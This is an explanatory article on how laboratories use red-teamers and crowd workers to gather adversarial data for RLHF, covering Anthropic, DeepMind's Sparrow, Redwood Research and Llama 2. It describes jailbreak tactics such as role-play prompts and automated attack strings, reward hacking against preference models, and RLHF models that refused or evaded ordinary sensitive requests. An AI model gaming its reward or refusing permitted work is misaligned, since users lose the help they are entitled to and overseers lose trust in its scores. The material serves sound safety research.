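# External red-teamers and crowd workers as sources of adversarial data for RLHF

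## What is adversarial data, and where does it enter RLHF?

Adversarial data consists of the prompts, conversations and judgements of answers that people or programs produce when they try to make an AI model fail. This probing for harmful or forbidden behaviour is usually called red teaming. AI laboratories do some red teaming with their own staff and pay or invite outsiders to do more. They use some of the resulting data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to produce answers that score highly on a second model, which models human judgement.

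RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It is now one part of post-training, the set of methods that labs apply after first training a model on a large amount of web text. Other parts include training on written example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

### From a prompt to a trained model

A language model that has only been pretrained on web text mostly just continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of questions with good answers, teaches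 the model to reply to the user. RLHF usually starts from a model trained this way.

Data collection starts with prompts. The model writes two or more candidate answers to each prompt, and a person picks between them. A comparison consists of a conversation, two candidate answers and the person's choice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked at the AI company Anthropic. A worker typed a message, saw two replies, chose one and continued the conversation from it, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Workers on ordinary tasks chose the more helpful reply. Red-teaming workers tried to draw out something harmful and chose the more harmful reply, and the training then treated the other reply as the better one.

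Raters choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) argue that ranking two answers takes less effort than giving each an exact score, and that people do it more consistently.

The laboratory then trains a preference model (also called a reward model) on the comparisons. This is usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single number, the score, for any answer it receives. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, the predicted probability that a person will choose A is

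P = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

A score difference of zero gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of −2 gives 0.12. A score has meaning only relative to other scores, since adding ten points to every score would change no prediction. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952.

Training adjusts the preference model to maximise the sum of log P over all the comparisons, which makes the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. Each comparison therefore pushes on the score difference with a strength of 1 − P. The push is 0.12 when the preference model already favours the right answer by two points, and 0.88, about seven times as strong, when it favours the wrong answer by two points. This means a comparison changes the preference model most where the model strongly favours the wrong answer. Attacks on a model that has already gone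 through RLHF are a good way to look for such cases, because a harmful reply that the model still produces may well be one that the preference model failed to mark down.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the preference model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The preference model replaces human raters at this step, so nobody reads the answers. Laboratories commonly subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Bai and colleagues used a penalty so small that they thought it might be unnecessary.

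Adversarial data enters this process twice. The red-teamer's choices train the preference model, and the red-teamer's prompts can then be reused in reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues, for example, trained their model on the prompts from their comparisons and a larger number written by another language model. Some laboratories use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on comparisons without a separate preference model. Adversarial comparisons have the same form in that method.

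### Why ordinary prompts leave gaps

A laboratory can collect judgements on only a tiny fraction of what the preference model will later have to score. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this fraction with two ratios, the share of all possible prompts that have received human feedback and the share of all possible answers to those prompts that have received it. The early LLaMA models choose each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so there are about 10^45 possible ten-token answers. A great many scoring functions fit the collected comparisons equally well, and almost all of them give wrong scores elsewhere.

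Ordinary use also covers some kinds of request much better than others. The workers who supplied helpfulness comparisons to Bai and colleagues asked questions, edited documents and talked over plans. A preference model trained on their choices learns to score cover letters, but it has to extrapolate to score a competent plan for a bank robbery. It is likely to score the plan too high, because these workers rewarded clear and thorough answers. Preference models that the team trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance when judging the other, and chat models that learned only from helpfulness comparisons were far easier to red-team than those that learned from both. The two sets of comparisons differed in both the prompts and the question the workers answered, so these results do not isolate the effect of hostile prompts. They are still strong evidence that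 good judgement of everyday requests does not carry over to dangerous ones.

A preference model can be quite trustworthy on data close to its training data. Bai and colleagues checked the formula's predictions against people's choices and found a very good match for helpfulness and slight under-confidence for the mixture, but they vouched for the scores only on data like that in the training set. One of their test items shows how a model fails on less similar data. It paired an honest admission of ignorance with a fluent but subtly wrong account of how American presidential elections work. People had written both replies, whereas every answer in the training data came from a model. The preference models scored the fluent account much higher.

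Another gap opens during training itself, because people judge answers from one version of the language model and reinforcement learning then produces a version that behaves differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward hacking as the optimised model moving into regions where the comparisons hardly constrain the score, so that it scores highly without giving better answers. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. They optimised a chat model against one preference model and checked it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the independent one. The team responded by giving workers new versions of the chat model to judge roughly every week, although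 this stage gathered only helpfulness comparisons.

Newer work has not solved the problem. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) starts from the observation that reward models often fail when their inputs are perturbed. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a preference model can do well on held-out comparisons while failing systematically on one group of prompts. For example, if one comparison in a hundred concerns a dangerous request, a preference model that misjudges all of these can still reach 99% overall accuracy.

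### Training data, test sets and findings

Laboratories often red-team to collect training data, but they can also use the transcript of an attack in two other ways, and people easily confuse the three.

Training on the transcript changes the model's parameters. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) trained a preference model for harmlessness on their crowd workers' choices.

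An adversarial prompt used in a test set does not change the model. The laboratory stores the prompt with a rule for judging the reply and runs the test on each new version. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for the image generator DALL-E 3. Open-ended red teaming had exposed weaknesses, including misleading images and self-harm imagery. Staff used the language model GPT-4 to generate more prompts like the red-teamers', then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or sufficiently rewrote requests that broke policy. Test prompts should stay out of training, because otherwise a good result could reflect memory of those prompts and reveal little about how the model handles new ones.

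Developers can also respond to a finding by changing a policy or a safeguard outside the model. Red-teamers working on DALL-E found a class of wordings that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice, which led to new safeguards and tests. Ahmad and colleagues write that when no existing policy covers a finding, staff must decide whether to create one or revise the behaviour they want from the model.

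Laboratories often do not disclose which of these uses a given campaign served. Ahmad and colleagues treat disclosure as the developer's choice. Their list of what a developer might publish includes the versions tested, the areas covered, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples that influenced decisions, but not whether the transcripts were used in training. They mention that testing an early version, before any safeguards, might inform the first rounds of post-training, but this could mean anything from using the transcripts directly to adjusting a plan. Laboratories also have a commercial reason not to disclose, since Lambert reports that the leading ones still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also notes that outsiders cannot check whether a finished model follows the instructions its annotators received. An announcement that experts red-teamed a model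 is therefore not evidence by itself that the model learned anything from them.

### Who the contributors are

An external red-teamer is anyone outside the developer's staff who does this work for it, paid or unpaid. Crowd workers take short tasks through an online platform, usually without a check on their expertise. Vendor contractors work for a data vendor, a company that recruits, manages and pays people to produce training data for laboratories. Domain experts have the knowledge of a field, such as biology or law, needed to judge how dangerous an answer is. Competition entrants attack a model in a public challenge, often for prize money. In-house staff do the same work as employees and often make the first decisions about what the outsiders should test.

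### Crowd workers against chatbots before RLHF

Researchers were paying crowd workers to break dialogue systems before they did so for RLHF. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019, mainly at Facebook AI Research) borrowed the idea from a contest format for secure software. The target was a classifier that labels messages as safe or offensive. Crowd workers earned points, with no cash value, for messages that they considered offensive but the classifier labeled safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on 1,000 such messages, then ran two more rounds in which a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier.

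About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third, where workers relied more on negation. On adversarial test messages, the classifier with adversarial training reached an F1 score of 67.6, while one trained on the same quantity of ordinary offensive messages reached 41.8. (F1 combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its flagged messages that are offensive, on a scale to 100.) This is the most direct evidence from the period that ordinary data leaves gaps, even when workers are writing offensive material on purpose. The test somewhat favoured the adversarially trained classifier, because the 300 offensive test messages came from the same game as the adversarial training data. On ordinary offensive messages, that classifier did worse than the other, scoring 83.7 against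 88.0.

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers attack the chatbot itself. In conversations of 14 turns, workers tried to goad a bot into unsafe replies and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other people then verified the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 utterances. About 40% of the utterances were offensive, and the bots produced a third of those. The researchers used most of the conversations to train a safety classifier, which ran alongside the chatbot and replaced flagged replies with a stock phrase or a change of subject. They held back 191 conversations as a test set, so this early collection already served two of the three uses.

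This work was not RLHF, because it collected labels on single replies rather than comparisons between replies. Two years later, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic took up the same task, but showed the worker two replies at each turn and asked which was more harmful.

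## How does an attack become training data, and does training on it help?

An attack becomes training data once somebody attaches a judgement to it. Anthropic had workers choose between two replies, while DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had participants try to make the model break a stated rule and then report whether they had succeeded. How a laboratory collects these judgements affects what a model can learn, and Anthropic's method had a side effect that its researchers later advised others to avoid.

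### Choosing the more harmful reply

Ganguli and colleagues report that the Anthropic worker first wrote a short description of the planned attack. The instructions asked for creativity, a single topic and no obvious profanity, and listed a few example topics. They left the worker to decide what counted as "harmful". The worker then chatted with an AI assistant, usually for one to four turns, and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each task consisted of five such conversations.

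Showing workers two replies to a message produced a comparison for the preference model. It also gave them two chances to catch a harmful reply, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred one reply. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

Before training, the researchers reversed the label so that the reply the worker had not chosen counted as the better one. Nobody had to write or describe a safe reply. Without the reversal, the same comparisons would teach the preference model to reward harm. When deciding whether to publish their attacks, Ganguli and colleagues considered the risk that others could use the data to train more harmful models.

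Suppose a worker asks for help with a bank robbery. Reply A sketches a plan and reply B declines. The worker picks A, and the training data therefore lists B as the better reply. If d is the score of B minus the score of A, the preference model's error on this comparison, called the loss, is

loss = −log P = log(1 + e^(−d))

where P is the predicted probability that B is the better reply and the logarithm is the natural one.

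| Score of B minus score of A | Predicted probability that B is better | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

When the preference model scores the robbery plan two points above the refusal, the loss is about 17 times as large as when it scores the refusal two points above the plan.

By the same arithmetic, a labelling mistake has a large effect on training. If the worker clicks on B by mistake, the label lists the robbery plan as the better reply. A preference model that correctly scored the other reply two points higher now has a loss of 2.13, and training pushes it towards the wrong answer about seven times as hard as the correct label would have pushed it towards the right one. The loss is the same whether the preference model or the worker made the mistake, so laboratories need separate checks on the quality of the data.

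A comparison also only ranks replies against each other. If both replies help with the robbery, the one with the less detailed plan counts as "better". The preference model learns which reply is worse, but the label doesn't mark either as unacceptable.

### How much of the data came from attacks

Bai and colleagues sorted their comparisons by the kind of model the workers were talking to. The base set came from a model trained to behave as though it had a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, but not trained on preferences. The next set came from rejection sampling, in which the model writes several replies (most often 16 here) and the system keeps those that a preference model scores highest. The last set came from regularly updated RLHF models, over about five weeks.

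| Model that workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base, without preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| With rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| After RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |

The base set was split almost evenly, but red-team comparisons made up only about 27% of the whole. About 95% of those red-team comparisons came from attacks on the base model. The preference model therefore learned mostly from the failures of a model that was fairly easy to break, and hardly at all from failures that remained after safety training. Ganguli and colleagues collected 7,871 attacks on RLHF models, but used these to measure the models. They trained their harmlessness preference model on comparisons from attacks on a model with no RLHF.

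For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues reused 137,000 prompts from the first two sets, including the red-team prompts, and added 369,000 written by a language model. The model being trained wrote new replies to the attackers' messages at this stage, so an attack could affect the final model even if the original pair of replies had been uninformative.

### Trying to break a named rule

DeepMind (2022) divided good behaviour into 23 written rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that can back up its factual claims with evidence from sources. A participant received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then said whether it had.

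These verdicts were used to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule in a conversation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Sparrow for replies that the rule model scored as unlikely to break any rule and for replies that people preferred in ordinary use. This training started from the participants' conversations, so Sparrow was trained to reply at points where people had been trying to make it break a rule.

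If the rule forbids threats and both of Sparrow's possible replies contain one, Anthropic's method would record the milder threat as the better reply. A rule model can give both a high probability of breaking the rule, say 0.9 and 0.7, so training can discourage both. The verdict also identifies what went wrong. In an Anthropic comparison, the worker may have picked a reply because it was insulting, dangerous or false, and the preference model has to infer the reason from many other examples.

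Named rules also let a laboratory direct participants' effort, for example by assigning one of the 23 rules more often if few people have tested it. Workers who choose their own topics tend to write similar attacks. Some of Anthropic's workers reused a template asking for insulting terms, changing only the target and the first letter, which raised their output without adding much variety.

However, the rule model has no label for a harm that the rules leave out. Red-teamers following Anthropic's open instructions produced some attacks that a list might well have missed, including a small cluster that subtly tried to draw out misinformation and another about cruelty to animals. Ganguli and colleagues later had reviewers sort a sample of 1,000 attacks using 20 topic tags, and the tag "Other" was common. They concluded that a fixed set of tags is unlikely to be comprehensive, and suggested combining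 a list of harms with open-ended attacks. A set of 23 rules is probably incomplete too.

### Why the models refused too much

At an earlier stage of Anthropic's project, many of the RLHF models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They might tell a user who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or other professional help. Bai and colleagues traced the problem largely to how they had collected the red-team data.

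Conversations with attackers were designed to get worse as they went on. At the first turn, the worker sent a harmful request and chose the worse of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. By the third turn, the assistant had usually been cooperating for a while, and both new replies followed on from that, so the better one was often only a little less bad. Workers never continued from a reply that handled the request well, so the assistant never had to handle further pressure after a good reply. Beyond the opening turn, the comparisons therefore contained almost no examples of a skilful reply to a harmful request, and the models learned from them what to avoid but very little about what to do instead.

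Without such examples, the model could still score well by refusing. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably earned a very good score on nearly any red-team prompt, and learning to recognise harmful requests is easier than learning to give useful help. Bai and colleagues checked this by comparing the model's scores during training with the scores of the replies that people had judged. On red-team prompts, the model's scores reached the upper tail of the collected data, where there were few human judgements to keep the preference model accurate. On helpfulness prompts, its scores stayed within the usual range. They concluded that they had trained the model too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness.

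More data of the same kind would not have solved this. If refusing counts as the least harmful reply, a model quickly learns to refuse and then has little left to improve. The researchers also wanted a "hostage negotiator" model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. Training one would have required comparisons between flat and thoughtful refusals, which workers rarely produced because they always continued the conversation from the worse reply.

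The team partly corrected the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also recommended that anyone training a harmless chatbot have workers choose the better reply and continue from there. But conversations built this way are less likely to reach the failures that appear only after several bad turns, and the researchers had originally had workers choose the worse reply so that they could fully exploit the model. In early trials of the alternative, provoking harm while picking the least harmful reply also confused some workers, which often led to errors in the data. As the loss example shows, such errors do the most damage where the preference model had been right.

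DeepMind's method avoids this confusion because the participant attacks first and gives a verdict afterwards. It still leaves an incentive to refuse, since a chatbot that declines everything would break few rules. Sparrow's training needed separate judgements of ordinary replies to discourage refusals.

### Did the trained models become harder to break?

Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks to find out which models were hardest to break. They tested models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four versions of each:

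- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt
- a prompted model with 14 example conversations that were helpful, honest and harmless
- a rejection sampling model, which wrote 16 replies with the prompted model and showed the worker the two that the preference model rated least harmful
- an RLHF model, which started from the prompted model and trained to raise the preference model's score

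The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they had. Most of the twelve models received between 1,100 and 3,100 attacks. The largest prompted model received 17,739, because the researchers also used those attacks to train the preference model.

The team measured success by the worker's rating and by the preference model's lowest score for any reply in the conversation. The two measures agree on some points but not on the one that attracted the most attention.

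| Question | Workers' ratings | Preference model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Do RLHF models get harder to break as they grow? | No clear trend | Yes |
| Is the prompted model safer than the plain one? | No visible difference | Little difference |
| Does rejection sampling help? | Yes, the most of any method | Yes, though RLHF matches it at the largest size |

The paper's summary reports that RLHF models become harder to red-team as they scale, but this finding relies on a preference model's scores. RLHF had trained the models to raise their scores from that same preference model, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that they expected the RLHF models to do well on this measure by design. A larger model may just be better at producing replies that score well, whether or not people would consider them safer. Anthropic had direct evidence that this can happen, from the test in which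 Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half.

Two other features of the experiment make the size trend hard to interpret. Each RLHF model was trained with a preference model of its own size, and Bai and colleagues had found that larger preference models are more robust, so some of the improvement could come from the larger preference model. The "harmlessness" score also came from a preference model that had learned to predict both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a higher score might partly reflect a more helpful reply.

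The workers' ratings are also imperfect. Each worker decided what counted as success, and reviewers who later read the same conversations often disagreed with one another. This noise could hide a real but modest trend with model size. Still, the preference model's scores tended to fall as workers' ratings of success rose, so the scores captured something that people recognised as harm. The later review covered only attacks on the largest prompted model and the largest RLHF model, so it cannot test the size trend, which is best treated as unproven.

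The evidence for rejection sampling is stronger. A rejection sampling model is the prompted model with a preference model filtering its responses, so comparing the two isolates the filter's effect. Workers did not know which model they were attacking, and they reported succeeding less often against the filtered one. Their reports do not depend on the preference model's own scores, so they are good evidence that a preference model trained partly on crowd workers' attacks can make a chatbot harder for crowd workers to break. However, the preference model was also trained on helpfulness comparisons, so the experiment does not show how much the attacks contributed. Ganguli and colleagues add that the filtered models tended to be harmless by being evasive, which accounts for some of the improvement.

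None of the methods eliminated harmful replies. Both rejection sampling and RLHF lowered average harmfulness, but many conversations still had very poor scores. Across all models, workers reported success in about 35% of their attacks.

Bai and colleagues also relied on people's judgements when they found that adding red-team comparisons to helpfulness ones makes a model much harder to red-team. Crowd workers talked to two models at once and chose between their replies, and the team converted these choices into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. The workers came from the same pool that had supplied the training data, so the result shows that the model learned this group's standards, and people with other views of harm might have ranked the models differently.

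There is also some evidence that the preference model learned more than the habits of one group of attackers. Bai and colleagues tested it on Xu and colleagues' Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set, which came from different chatbots, and it gave significantly lower scores to replies that people had marked as harmful. The test covered only the first reply in each conversation, so it left out the long build-ups that make some attacks work.

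Sparrow's results point the same way. Participants who tried to trick the trained chatbot into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind reports that its original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often, which implies a rate of about 24%. Sparrow had also learned from people's ordinary preferences, so these figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from the attacks or from the rule model. The 8% is also not comparable to the 35% that Anthropic's workers reported, because DeepMind's participants had to get the chatbot to break a specific rule, while Anthropic's decided for themselves what counted as success.

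### Measuring robustness in minutes of human effort

A cleaner test came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how long people took to find a failure in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They chose a task simple enough for non-experts to judge. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier had to block any continuation that introduced a physical injury to a character. The experiment did not use RLHF, and the classifier learned from labels on single passages. But like a preference model, it judged text that another model had written, and it could fail in similar ways.

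The researchers first trained a classifier on 166,210 passages based on fan fiction, about 10% of which contained an injury. They then ran three rounds of attack:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand. They could submit one if they believed it contained an injury and the classifier gave it a score below 0.05, meaning a 5% chance of injury.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' passages, which added 12,514 more.
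- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the score and suggested replacements, which added 4,904.

People labelled the results of each round, and the researchers then trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. Some submissions turned out to contain no injury and became examples of safe text.

Adding data usually improves a classifier, so the researchers kept the total constant. Each time they added attack passages, they removed the same number of ordinary ones, so any improvement over the original must come from the kind of data, not the quantity. About 11% of the final classifier's training data came from attacks.

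Contractors then attacked the original classifier and the final one. The table gives the average time to find a successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Original classifier | After training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The time doubled in both cases, and the remaining failures tended to be less blatant. In the main comparison between classifiers, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier every day without saying which it was, and other contractors confirmed that the passages contained an injury. As a measure of robustness, the time has a clear advantage over a preference model's score, because the classifier cannot improve its result by learning to match the judge's preferences.

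Training on attacks did no measurable harm to performance on ordinary stories. With a very strict threshold, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages. Because the threshold was so strict, every version of the classifier also blocked about a quarter of harmless passages. With only two misses, there was almost no room for improvement, and only a large decline would have been visible.

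Later that year, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the Redwood Research team wrote that their first announcement had been too positive. They had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, but training on attacks had not reduced the failure rate on randomly chosen stories or eliminated blatant failures. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, one researcher found a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

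The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Text produced by swapping individual words often reads oddly, and a classifier can learn to flag odd text without getting any better at recognising injuries. Contractors also reused simple tactics that worked. The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the rewriting tool, so a successful tactic kept working for a long time. More frequent updates might have forced contractors to find new tactics.

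Redwood Research's instructions caused another problem. They told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. The easiest way was to make the injury vague, so most passages were borderline. One typical example only hinted that someone had cut a throat the day before. The classifier therefore had few blatant cases to learn from. The team thought rewarding contractors for the most blatant failures would have worked better. Anthropic's instruction to choose the more harmful reply pushed its workers toward blatant failures, but it also produced the shortage of good replies that led to excessive refusals.

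The models were small, which limits what the project can show about the method. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the final classifier still classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages in its validation set as free of injury. Redwood Research concluded that its models were not capable enough to learn much from about 6,000 human attacks. The team did not take the disappointing results as proof that training on attacks fails, because their own choices could explain them.

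Anthropic's red-teaming left a similar gap. Ganguli and colleagues report that their own staff found a class of successful attacks missing from the crowd workers' data. When staff asked the RLHF model to play a malevolent character, it produced offensive replies. The model had learned to refuse many harmful requests, but not requests for the same kind of content within a role.

### Llama 2 and attacks from a different source

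If a model only learns to recognise the attacks in its training data, people can get around its defences by changing their style of attack. A stronger test uses kinds of attack the model has not seen. One piece of evidence comes from Meta's Llama 2 chat models (*Llama 2*, 2023), whose safety training included several rounds in which people attacked the models by hand.

*HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for automated attacks, compared Llama 2 with many other models. The Llama 2 chat models had already been the most resistant to GCG, an attack in which a program searches for a string of text that makes a model comply. In HarmBench's tests, they were also the most resistant to many other attacks. Strings found by a program look very different from the messages people write, so these results are at least consistent with manual red-teaming having given the models some general resistance.

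The comparison cannot show that red-teaming was responsible for Llama 2's lead. Llama 2 differed from the other models in its original training data, its fine-tuning and much else, and *HarmBench* did not test a version of it without the red-team data. Two other model families had also been trained against adversarial prompts. One was fine-tuned on data that included prompts from Anthropic's published red-team dataset, and the other went through red-teaming and reinforcement learning with a reward model for harmlessness. Llama 2 still did better than both against many of the attacks, so the presence of such data alone cannot explain its lead. The amount and quality of the data could matter, and so could parts of Meta's training unrelated to red-teaming.

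To measure how much training on human attacks helps, a laboratory would have to train the same model with and without them, replace the missing data with an equal amount of ordinary data, and have new attackers and independent judges test both versions. Redwood Research came closest, but it used a small classifier and a narrow task. Its results and Anthropic's date from 2022 and come from models far weaker than those of 2026. They support the claim that training on human attacks makes the same kinds of attack harder, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating how much such data would help a current model already trained on several years of attacks.

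## How do laboratories find and screen crowd workers and contractors?

People who attack a model to produce training data usually have to both provoke the model and judge its replies. A person can be good at one and poor at the other, and a laboratory has to choose workers before it has seen much evidence of either skill. In 2022, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each published an account of how they hired these workers. The platforms and pay rates in those papers are now out of date, but the papers give enough detail to infer what each selection method favors.

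### Recruiting in 2022

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected red-team attacks from 324 workers in the United States between November 2021 and June 2022. They recruited 307 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers. They paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and Upwork workers $20 an hour.

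For Anthropic's wider data collection, Bai and colleagues relied partly on Mechanical Turk's own screening by inviting workers with its "Masters" qualification, which Amazon grants based on past work. They also tried the general and international workforce and found the quality considerably lower, though they judged this from spot-checks, not a systematic study. Workers earn the qualification on other clients' tasks, so it is better evidence of reliability than of skill at attacking chatbots.

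OpenAI hired a much smaller team of about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors produced training data for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions.

DeepMind recruited workers for Sparrow through an online crowdsourcing platform and accepted only people who lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*).

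About 50 of Anthropic's roughly 300 red-teamers produced around 80% of the attacks. A laboratory that recruits hundreds of people on an open platform may therefore end up with data that mostly reflects the habits of a few dozen people it can't identify in advance.

Workers' pay was also a small part of the project's cost. Ganguli and colleagues estimated it at $60,000 or more, or about $1.54 for each of the 38,961 attacks. They estimated that engineering time and training and running the models raised the total at least tenfold. On those figures, doubling every worker's pay would have added no more than about 10% to the project's cost.

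### Paying by the task or by the hour

Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers could finish at least two sets of conversations an hour, according to Ganguli and colleagues. Two sets an hour come to between $15 and $19. California's minimum wage was $15 in 2022, so a worker at exactly that pace and on the lowest rate only just reached it. A worker's hourly earnings depended heavily on speed:

| Time for five conversations | Hourly earnings at $7.50 a set | Hourly earnings at $9.50 a set |
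|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $22.50 | $28.50 |
| 30 minutes | $15.00 | $19.00 |
| 40 minutes | $11.25 | $14.25 |

Because workers are paid per set, someone who finishes a set in 20 minutes earns twice as much per hour as someone who takes 40, even if the slower worker used the time to think of a better attack. Ganguli and colleagues link this incentive to the workers who reused one template for insulting terms. Once a template works, filling in new words takes almost no time, and the resulting set pays the same as a set of five original attacks.

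Workers paid by the task, unlike those paid by the hour, also aren't paid for time lost to delays. The Anthropic team raised the rate per task when workers reported that the rejection sampling models were slower, and it frequently paid bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who ran into technical problems.

Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork because workers there were paid by the hour and gained nothing by rushing. However, they also produced less. The regular workers came in roughly equal numbers from Upwork and Mechanical Turk, but those from Mechanical Turk usually produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a week. The difference in pay was only part of the reason, because the Mechanical Turk workers also chose to take on more work.

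The team later also let Upwork workers edit one of the model's replies, and the system stored the edited reply as better than the original. Rewriting a reply takes longer than clicking on one, so a worker on a flat rate per conversation would have had little reason to do it.

Neither arrangement directly rewards a worker for finding a new kind of failure. Paying for each successful attack would come closer, but someone has to judge success. Anthropic's workers rated their own attacks, and a bonus based on those ratings would have given them a reason to exaggerate. A laboratory would need independent judges and would have to refuse payment for minor variations on attacks it had already bought.

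DeepMind's policy required researchers to pay each participant at least the living wage for the place where the participant lived, and an independent ethics committee reviewed the rates. This minimum protects workers from very low earnings, but it doesn't determine whether they earn more by working quickly or carefully.

### OpenAI's test of judgement

OpenAI wanted contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups of people and good at spotting potentially harmful text. Ouyang and colleagues tested a pool of candidates in four ways:

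- **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings. This covered toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental and political text, among other kinds. The researchers had labelled the same items and measured how often a candidate agreed with them.
- **Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
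- **Writing replies.** Candidates answered a small set of sensitive prompts that called for some nuance. The researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7 and averaged the scores.
- **Recognising different sensitivities.** Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They treated these as soft cut-offs and made the final choice by judgement, using anonymised results. They wanted a team that could recognise offence across many communities, but for legal reasons they could not hire contractors on demographic criteria, so they asked candidates about cultural groups instead. Candidates assessed their own knowledge, so the question favours confident people as well as knowledgeable ones.

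How strict a 75% cut-off is depends on the share of test items that are sensitive. If 20 of 100 items are sensitive, a candidate who flags nothing agrees with the researchers on the other 80 and passes, despite missing every sensitive item. On a test with equal numbers of sensitive and harmless items, the same candidate would score only 50%.

Test length also matters. On a 40-item test, a candidate who would agree with the researchers 70% of the time in the long run has about a 31% chance of scoring at least 75% by luck, and one who would agree 80% of the time has about a 16% chance of scoring below 75%. Soft cut-offs therefore make sense, especially when a laboratory can combine several tests.

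OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT selected contractors who shared the researchers' view of what is sensitive and could write a tactful answer. It did not select attackers, and OpenAI had little reason to look for any, because most of the prompts for training the reward model came from customers, and contractors marked only about 7% of the training prompts as sensitive. OpenAI also told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, so the labels only partly used the sensitivity to harm that it had screened for.

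OpenAI also hired a comparison group from the same vendors without giving them the test. These people produced no training data and only judged the finished models. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened contractors. The difference is larger than the margins of error Ouyang and colleagues report (1.3 and 1.5 percentage points).

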